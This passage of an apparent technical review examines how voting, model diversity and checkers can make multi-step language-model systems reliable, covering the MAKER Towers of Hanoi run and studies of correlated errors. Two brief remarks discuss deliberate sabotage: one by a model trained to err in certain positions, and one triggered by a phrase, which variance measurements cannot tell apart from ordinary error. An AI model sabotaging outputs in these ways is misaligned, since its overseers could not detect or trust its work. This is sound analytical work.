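Zhao and colleagues also show that no way of counting votes can avoid this growth in general. Their example is a binary tree in which every fork has one correct branch, and each call picks it with probability ½ + γ/2. A wrong turn leads to forks that look like all the others, so nothing later reveals the mistake. On such a tree, any strategy that samples only at the current fork and gets no feedback needs at least (n/4γ²) ln(n/8δ) calls on average, which matches the theorem's dependence on γ, n and δ up to constant factors. To do better, a system needs another source of information, such as a checker that tests whether a step is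 right.

The assumption that the margin holds at every state is demanding. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with large numbers. They had previously measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, which predicts that 45% of chains would be correct, and 51 out of 100 were. But the rate of wrong samples varied sharply from state to state. The average error rate is enough to predict roughly how often a chain fails without voting. It is much less useful for predicting the effect of voting, because whether a chain succeeds can depend on the states where the model is usually wrong.

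### Voting at every step: MAKER

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran the most ambitious test of step-by-step voting the year before, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They built a system called MAKER and ran it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models that wrote out the whole solution themselves did well up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

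MAKER splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model receives the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. A program then passes the winning answer to the next call. The model never has to read thousands of earlier moves, which could distract it, and each answer is short enough that several copies can match it exactly.

The voting rule is "first to ahead by k". The system keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that the right answer has probability p and that there is only one wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right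 ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, which means that

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the winning margin makes a mistake about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead k | Chance of error at one step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no errors |
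|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 0.01% | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 99% |

Voting until one answer leads by three takes only slightly more than three votes on average, because the first three votes nearly always agree and extra votes are needed only when they don't. Yet it gives a wrong answer about a tenth as often as a fixed vote among five copies.

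Choosing the right k requires knowing p. With p = 0.6, stopping at a lead of three picks the wrong answer 23% of the time. One such step among a million would hardly change the average error rate but would ruin the run almost one time in four. *BARS* (2026) describes other stopping rules for votes among language models. One stops when the last few answers are all the same. Another requires a lead that grows with the square root of the number of votes so far, which makes it harder for an early lucky streak to decide the vote.

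### How the cost grows

Because each extra vote of lead cuts errors by a constant factor, the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For p = 0.99, a task 99 times longer needs a lead just one vote larger. To finish s steps without an error with probability t, Meyerson and colleagues derive

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

A 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead of four votes if p = 0.99 and eight if p = 0.9. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps, s. This model assumes that each step has only one possible wrong answer, and under that assumption no lead is large enough when p is one half or lower.

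The cost rises much faster when each call covers several steps, because two samples count as votes for the same answer only if they match on every step. A sample covering m steps is entirely correct with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the most likely wrong answer contains one particular mistake and has probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The odds between these two answers are still p to 1 − p, so putting more steps in each call doesn't raise the required lead. But as m grows, most samples match neither answer and add to the cost without helping to decide the vote. The cost of the whole task is therefore multiplied by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹.

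With p = 0.99, calls that cover ten steps make the task only 9% more expensive than single-step calls do. Calls that cover 100 steps make it 2.7 times as expensive, and calls that cover 1,000 steps make it about 23,000 times as expensive. By this formula, a task given to a reliable model doesn't have to be split into single steps, as long as each call is short enough that it usually contains no mistake. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that p may fall as the model's answers get longer, which would be another reason to keep calls short.

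### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated p for several models by testing them on a random sample of steps. Some small models without built-in reasoning had error rates comparable to those of more advanced models and were much cheaper. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that a lead of three would give it at least a 95% chance of success. A lead of three is enough whenever the error rate per call is below about 0.36%. The model made mistakes on only about one move in a thousand, whereas the table for p = 0.99 assumes one in a hundred.

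The first vote at each step used a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses its most probable next fragment of text. Later votes used 0.1, which allows a little randomness. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It would also have succeeded under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts, so those rounds accounted for nearly all of the computing cost.

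The system counted a response as a vote only if it was in the right format and no longer than 750 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Otherwise, it discarded the response and sampled again. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. One discarded response, from step 539,011, shows why. The model lost track of which disk lay on top of a peg and listed three legal moves where the instructions implied only one. It then rechecked the same moves repeatedly until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

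Discarding long or badly formatted responses barely changed the average error rate, because there were few of them. It had a larger effect on how often the first two votes at a step were both wrong. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, this would happen at only one or two steps in the whole run. It happened much more often when the system accepted long responses, and especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding these responses removed part of the excess. If they had been kept, the formula for independent votes would have overstated the system's reliability.

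An earlier test had not revealed the problem. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. By the 3/N rule, double errors could still occur at up to 0.03% of steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle. Because one wrong move makes the whole chain fail, a few hundred steps with a high error rate would be far too many, and the test was too small to rule them out.

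Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, more than any other step. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg instead. Wrong answers with this move recorded the resulting position in two ways, with disk 13 at either the start or the end of the list. Votes counted together only if they matched exactly, so votes for this move were split between two candidates. The right answer eventually won, and samples drawn afterwards increased its lead. The vote would have been closer if the model had recorded the wrong position the same way every time.

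### What made the run possible

It helped that the prompt contained the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover a plan. The strategy alternates between two rules. After a move of any other disk, the smallest disk moves one peg clockwise. After a move of the smallest disk, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. These rules leave exactly one right answer at every step, so copies that follow the rules correctly agree without any discussion. In many other tasks, such as programming problems, there can be several correct solutions, which would split the vote.

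The position of the disks also contains all the information needed for the next call, and a program can pass it on without loss as a few short lists of numbers. Defending a network or negotiating a contract requires much more context, some of it unwritten. Because the right move is known for every position, the team could also measure p in advance and choose k accordingly. A builder would have to guess on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

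Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the experiment tests execution, the ability to carry out a given plan, and they leave finding a plan for later work. They also respond to the objection that a short computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly. They use the puzzle only to measure whether a system of language models can carry out a long series of steps, and known answers help with that.

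The flawless run is a single success, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The stronger evidence is that the number of undecided steps fell as the formula predicts, which suggests that the right answer had a clear margin at almost every step.

Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that small steps could make AI systems safer, since each copy sees little of the task and has a narrow job that is easy to audit. Their experiment doesn't test this. It shows that voting can remove errors that come from sampling, but every vote came from the same trained model. If training had produced a model that deliberately made a wrong move in some positions, all the copies would have shared that fault.

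### Later and harder tests

No other team appears to have published a replication of the million-step run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* includes a small experiment in which the system has to find the steps itself. Some copies propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. The system then votes on the solutions and on how to combine them. With gpt-4.1-mini, accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% for the product of two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers, well short of the reliability in the main experiment. The task also has only one right answer, which makes voting straightforward.

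*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER through a theory in which splitting a task and cross-checking each piece can keep the error rate near zero at a depth where a single model would almost certainly fail. The paper acknowledges that the theory matches MAKER only in structure, because it concerns sound local checks, which never certify a false result, whereas votes are random and can be wrong.

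Zhao and colleagues tried splitting on more varied problems. They linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, with each problem using the answer to the previous one. When GPT-6 Astra received a whole chain in one call, it got the final answer right for 65 of 70 chains. When it received one problem at a time, with only the information needed to solve it, and a checker accepted or rejected each answer, it got all 70 right. The second method didn't use voting, and it used about two and a half times as much input text. Because it also added a checker, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from splitting alone.

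## Errors that copies share

The assumption that copies err independently affects the results of the voting formulas more than any other. Under that assumption, eleven copies that each answer wrongly 5% of the time produce a wrong majority about 6 times in a million. If the copies always err together, the majority is wrong 50,000 times in a million, as often as a single copy.

Repeated samples from one model are independent for a fixed question, because a program makes fresh random draws for each. Across different questions, however, their errors are correlated. If one copy gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so other copies are more likely to get it wrong too. This happened to a mild degree in the MAKER run, where the first two votes at a step were both wrong more often than expected from the average error rate.

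### The common-shock floor

The simplest model of shared error adds one number, ρ. With probability ρ, all the copies share a single outcome, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they err independently, each with probability ε. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, call this the common-shock law. Under it, ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The vote fails with probability

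P(wrong vote) = ρε + (1 − ρ) × P(wrong vote if independent).

Extra votes shrink only the second term, so the failure rate cannot fall below ρε, which is 0.5% when ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1.

| Number of votes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.15% | 2.86% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.60% | 2.56% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 101 | negligible | 0.50% | 2.50% |

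With ρ = 0.1, five votes bring the error rate within a tenth of a percentage point of the floor, and adding 96 more hardly helps. A floor of 0.5% may be good enough for a single question, but the thousand-call system described earlier would fail 99% of the time. Reducing that system's failure rate to 1% with copies that err 5% of the time requires a ρ below 0.0002.

### A failure rate for each input

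Giving each input its own failure rate p, and having the copies err independently at that rate, is more realistic than assuming a shock that strikes all the copies at random. When an input has two possible answers and p is above one half, a majority vote among enough copies will almost certainly be wrong, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. With many votes, the floor on the overall failure rate is therefore the share of inputs with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half. If there are more than two possible answers, the floor is the share of inputs on which some wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

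The common-shock law is a special case. With ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the copies always fail on 0.5% of inputs, never fail on 9.5%, and fail 5% of the time on the other 90%. The earlier populations with bad samples and with bad inputs are the extremes ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, respectively.

Knowing the average failure rate ε and the correlation ρ isn't enough to find the floor. All three populations in this table have ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1.

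| Failure rates across inputs | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock, as above | 1.15% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 14.5% on about a third of inputs, zero on the rest | 1.97% | 0.84% | negligible | 0 |
| 60% on 1.5% of inputs, 4.1% on the rest | 1.49% | 1.12% | 1.51% | 1.55% |

The second population does worst with three votes and best with 101, because its copies never fail more than half the time on any input. In the third, the failure rate starts to rise again after a few votes, because adding votes makes failure increasingly certain on inputs where copies fail 60% of the time.

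A measured ε and ρ do limit how high the floor can be. Anchan and Sen show that, for ε below one half,

floor ≤ ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

The variance of p across inputs is ρε(1 − ε). An input adds to the floor only if its p is at least ½ − ε above the average, and the variance limits the share of inputs that can be that far above it. For ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, that share is at most about 2.3%, so the true floor could be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%, which is more than four times the common-shock figure.

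Researchers often convert the correlation ρ among n votes into an "effective" number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ. In an example from *Odds Law*, the vote share of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. The effective number doesn't give the failure rate, and putting it into the formula for independent votes can be badly misleading, because that formula sets no lower limit on the failure rate.

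### The Six Sigma Agent claim

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a vendor of AI agents, claim that voting can tolerate almost any correlation between the copies' errors. They aim for 3.4 defects per million, a manufacturing standard. Their system splits a job into small actions, runs five copies on each, and runs up to eight more when the vote is close. For 11 voters, each wrong 5% of the time, they put the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99.

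Their own formula, which is the common-shock formula above, contradicts this. With ρ = 0.99, its first term alone is 4.95%, or 49,500 defects per million. The mistake comes in solving for ρ. If T is the target and P is the failure rate of an independent vote, the vote meets the target when

ρ ≤ (T − P) / (ε − P).

The numerator should be T − P, but the published expression has ε − T. The published fraction therefore equals one minus the correct limit, which is the share of cases in which the voters must err independently. With 11 voters, P is 5.8 per million, which exceeds the target even if the voters' errors are uncorrelated. Thirteen voters reduce P to about 1 per million and allow a correlation of up to about 0.00005.

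Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 after raising the randomness of sampling, and about 0.08 between model families. By their formula, even a correlation of 0.08 means at least 4,000 defects per million. Yet they report 3.4 per million on each of three business tasks: processing financial documents, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. They write in an appendix that these rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so the rates appear to be calculated by assuming independence rather than measured. They concede that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

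### How often different models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a test collection run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Including all questions would have revealed less about shared errors, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right.

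When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

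They then estimated which features of a pair are associated with more agreement. On Helm, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy made a much larger difference. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, slightly less than sharing a company or a base architecture did. In both datasets, models from different companies still shared a large part of their errors.

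Better models agree more when they are wrong, perhaps because models are converging on the same way of handling a question. Kim and colleagues point to research in which separately built networks developed similar internal representations. The questions may also contribute. Accurate models get the easy ones right, so a larger share of the questions they miss will have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

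Faulty answer keys may account for some shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on a hard test of more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, and for six of those seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers these cases exceptional. But faulty questions make up a larger share of a strong model's measured errors than of a weak one's, so they could exaggerate the effect of accuracy.

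Agreement on a wrong option indicates whether wrong votes will concentrate on one answer, but not how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured these simultaneous errors in language models acting as judges of other outputs. Among highly accurate frontier models, the average correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, even when they came from different providers.

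### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions without internet access. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

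The hardest questions show where such errors come from. Some were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and at least one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. On others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but the models chose a concrete option. One question had a mistaken answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote was right about 84% of the time, almost ten points above the 15 models' average of about 74.6%, and it beat 11 of them. It trailed Gemini partly because the weakest models, which scored below 60%, had the same vote as the strongest. But 15 independent voters, each with an accuracy of 74.6%, would be right about 98% of the time, and most of the gap between 98% and 84% must come from questions on which many models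 fail together.

The models' answers also grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce a panel of models that make much the same mistakes.

### Bias and variance in one model

Copies of one model can make the same error almost every time. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages that contained the answers. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used language models to stand in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Five runs were not measurably better than one for either model.

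Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the errors that a model repeats from those that vary between runs. They put the same question to a fixed model at least 30 times and compare its average answer with the right one. The difference is the bias, the spread of single answers around the average is the variance, and

error = bias² + variance.

If a run on a question with two possible answers scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the average score is p, the probability that a run is wrong. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Variance therefore makes up 0.09 of the 0.10 error on a question that the model gets wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.09 of the 0.90 error on one that it gets wrong 90% of the time.

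Averaging n runs divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found both effects in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They drew 320 answers to each GPQA science question and averaged the resulting probabilities in groups of up to 32. Independent draws have to behave like this, so the experiment confirms the theory but adds little to what we know about the model. Unlike averaging, voting can also remove or increase the bias on a question.

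This split is closely related to ρ. In the two-answer case, averaged over all inputs, variance makes up a share (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the total error. With ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, that is about 86%. For a given error rate, a larger share of variance means copies have fewer errors in common.

Hägele and colleagues mainly found that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasons for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so they also compared different answers to the same question. The longer answers still had a larger share of variance, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance than small ones on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, though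 that second trend was noisy.

This is encouraging for voting on long tasks, but bias can grow even as variance's share of the error rises. If the error grows from 0.2 to 0.6 while variance's share rises from 50% to 60%, the squared bias grows from 0.10 to 0.24. A large share of variance also doesn't guarantee that voting will help. If a model picks the right one of four options 30% of the time and the wrong ones 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, half of its squared error is variance, but a large vote will almost always pick the wrong answer.

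The measurements may also overstate how much voting can help. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt between runs on the science and general-knowledge questions, so some of the variance comes from the prompt and wouldn't appear among copies given the same prompt. They also note that combining attempts is impractical when a model acts in the world and can't undo its actions before trying again.

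Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the tasks they studied involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where such a mismatch exists.

Another objection, more important for reliability amplification, is that we can't tell from the amount of variance why a model failed. Deliberate sabotage in a random 1% of runs produces almost pure variance, as do ordinary mistakes at that rate. Sabotage triggered by a particular phrase appears as bias on inputs that contain the phrase.

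### Diversity as a remedy

Engineers tried to make software failures independent long before language models. In N-version programming, separate people write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by running 27 versions, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs each. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult case. In the terms used above, p varied between inputs, which is enough to make separately built systems fail together.

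Models from different families also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

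| Test | Vote of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

More elaborate ways of counting votes, which gave more weight to accurate models or estimated each model's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one in which the models' errors were independent. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. On such items, an answer counted as wrong may be a defensible reading, so errors might be less correlated on a task with clearer answers.

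Still, the correlation of 0.08 in *The Six Sigma Agent* looks too low given these numbers. Mixing models of different strengths may help more than mixing models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combinations of frontier and open-weight models gave the most accurate majority votes.

But weaker models also lower the average accuracy. Suppose adding them cuts the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 but raises the average error rate from 5% to 8%. Under the common-shock law, the floor then rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, so the more diverse panel is worse.

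Varying the prompts is a simpler way to make copies differ. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a mathematics competition with 50 problems. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, voted on each answer. With identical prompts, they solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Nitarach then told some of the copies to begin with small cases, to work backwards or to classify the problem first. Three mixtures of these prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, within the normal variation between runs. When all eight copies used one of the alternative strategies, they scored 36 to 39, so any gain in diversity came with a loss of accuracy.

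Nitarach also tested an even mixture of prompts at a lower temperature, where varied prompts should help most because the copies' random draws differ less. The mixture scored 36, compared with 38 for identical prompts at the same temperature. Switching to a smaller model with the same number of votes lowered the score by about eight points. Nitarach argues that varied prompts failed because the copies' errors were already uncorrelated. But the formula used to estimate the correlation always gives −1/(N − 1) for N votes, whatever the data, so it can't support this explanation. The scores show only that these prompts didn't help.

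Training models on separate data would address a cause of shared errors that new prompts and random seeds don't change. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Bradley found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a coding model, made unusual errors compared with the other models, perhaps because of its training. Bradley also suggests more varied training data as one reason proprietary models seemed to differ from one another more than open models did. Neither observation shows whether such models are more accurate when they vote together. Developers can also undo the benefit of separate data by training one model on another's answers.

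Adding information fixes some shared errors better than adding a new voter does. If the models fail because a resolution is missing from the prompt, supplying it can lower every copy's failure rate. In other cases, the right answer is already among the candidates. An analysis by the hosts of Nitarach's competition found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45 or 46 of 50 private problems at least once in 20 attempts, roughly six more than the voting system's average. In the Colombian study, the candidates also included the right answer for nearly all the questions. Counting votes discards these correct answers when only a minority of copies give them, and recovering them requires judging answers by something other than how many copies gave them.

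## Sampling many answers and letting a checker choose

A system can sample many answers from the base policy and return one that a checker accepts, or the one that the checker scores highest. The checker may be a program that runs tests, another model or a person. Because it judges each answer separately, it can recover a right answer that would lose a vote among the samples, and one good sample in a thousand can be enough.

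### Coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that N independent samples include a right answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each independent sample has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct (the coverage) is 63% for 100 samples and over 99.99% for 1,000. Coverage keeps rising with more samples on any problem the model can solve at all, even when a vote would almost certainly be wrong.

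Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Choosing among the samples was much harder. The team tried a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of the three was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. When the team read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that ended in the right answer, over 90% used valid reasoning that a better checker could have recognised.

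More samples raised the score when a program could test the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, making 250 attempts per problem raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% to 56%. But the same tests both picked out a solution and decided whether it counted as solved. The 56% therefore measures coverage, the share of problems where at least one attempt passed the tests, and not how many of the accepted fixes were right.

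A model's average accuracy can make coverage look easier to raise than it is. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the MATH samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten samples if all the problems were equally hard. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in samples from Gemma-7B, a Google model, raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently, but they mostly failed on the same problems.

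### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every question, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A sample is both right and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and both wrong and accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. If the system resamples until the checker accepts something, the answer it returns is right with probability

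0.855 / (0.855 + 0.02) = 97.7%.

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. Drawing more samples can't lower it further, because the checker's earlier rejections don't change the odds that the answer it finally accepts is right.

Iyengar gives the general formula. Let a be the probability that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the probability that the checker accepts it at all. A system that draws up to N samples returns a right answer with probability

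(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

In the example, the chance of returning a correct answer is 85.5% with one sample, 96.2% with two and 97.5% with three. It then levels off at 97.7%, because extra samples only make it less likely that the checker rejects every answer.

Retrying can be much less useful when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%, and the checker judges each new sample afresh. Resampling until the checker accepts an answer then gives 90% accuracy, the same as having no checker, because the system keeps trying on the hard questions until the checker accepts a wrong answer. Answers accepted at the first attempt are right 97.7% of the time, but this falls to 73% at the second attempt and 14% at the third, since a question whose first two answers were rejected is probably one the model can't answer.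 This system would do better to abstain after a rejection.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar effect in programming. Their checker was the short test suite that comes with the HumanEval programming problems, and a much longer suite determined which programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the short tests lost between zero and eight points, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. For weak models, the best number could be zero when a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned.

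Abstaining has a drawback too, since checkers sometimes reject right answers. Iyengar studied a coding agent with a language model as its checker on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software faults. When the agent had only one attempt, discarding fixes that the checker scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Returning the highest-scoring answer also has a ceiling. As samples accumulate, accuracy approaches that of answers at the top of the checker's scale, where its scores may or may not be reliable. One scoring system that Iyengar tested picked right answers 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA's science questions, it picked right answers about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a language model that accepted or rejected answers.

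The ceiling can also change with the model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the short tests 1.5% of the time, while wrong programs from GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they reported how often a passing program is wrong, which is higher for weak models. Both findings can be true. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at Iyengar's pass rates about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's.

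In iterated amplification, each round should produce a more capable model, so a builder who measured the checker on the previous model could underestimate how often it accepts the new model's mistakes. Resetting the acceptance threshold for each model removed this effect in Iyengar's tests of reward models, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to reset.

### Repeating the check

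A stricter system puts each answer through m checks and accepts it only if it passes all of them. If the checks err independently, a right answer passes with probability 0.95ᵐ and a wrong one with probability 0.20ᵐ. Among accepted answers, the odds of error (the probability of a wrong answer divided by that of a right one) are

(0.1/0.9) × (0.20/0.95)ᵐ.

Each extra check divides the odds by 4.75.

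| Checks per answer | Error rate of accepted answers | Right answers that pass | Samples per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 95% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 90% | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 86% | 1.29 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 74% | 1.51 |

Six independent checks would lower the failure rate to the one in 100,000 that the thousand-call system needs, with a modest amount of computation. But if the checker always accepts the same fifth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, the error rate never falls below about 2.3%, no matter how many times the system repeats the check.

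Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, describes a function that looks up an item in a list of three. The function should return a default value for any position outside the list. The checker tries positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, counting from 0. A faulty repair that guards only against positions that are too high passes all four tests, but returns the last item for position −1. The checker would accept this repair no matter how many times it repeated the same tests.

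Language models used as judges vary more than a test suite, but their verdicts on the same answer are still far from independent. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, a wrong answer would pass five checks by randomly chosen judges 3.4% of the time. But a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and these answers alone raise the rate to at least about 8%.

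Taking a majority among judges can even lower the ceiling on accuracy, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 samples the system's accuracy rose by 4.8 points. The extra calls also use money that could pay for more samples. When a judge call cost as much as a sample, nine calls per answer was the worst policy tested on both benchmarks.

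Lu proves that repeating independent checks on a fixed candidate answer makes the verdict more reliable. If the checker accepts any given candidate with a probability of either at most one third or at least two thirds, the majority verdict of N checks differs from the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for 83 checks. Repetition does not change which answers the checker tends to accept.

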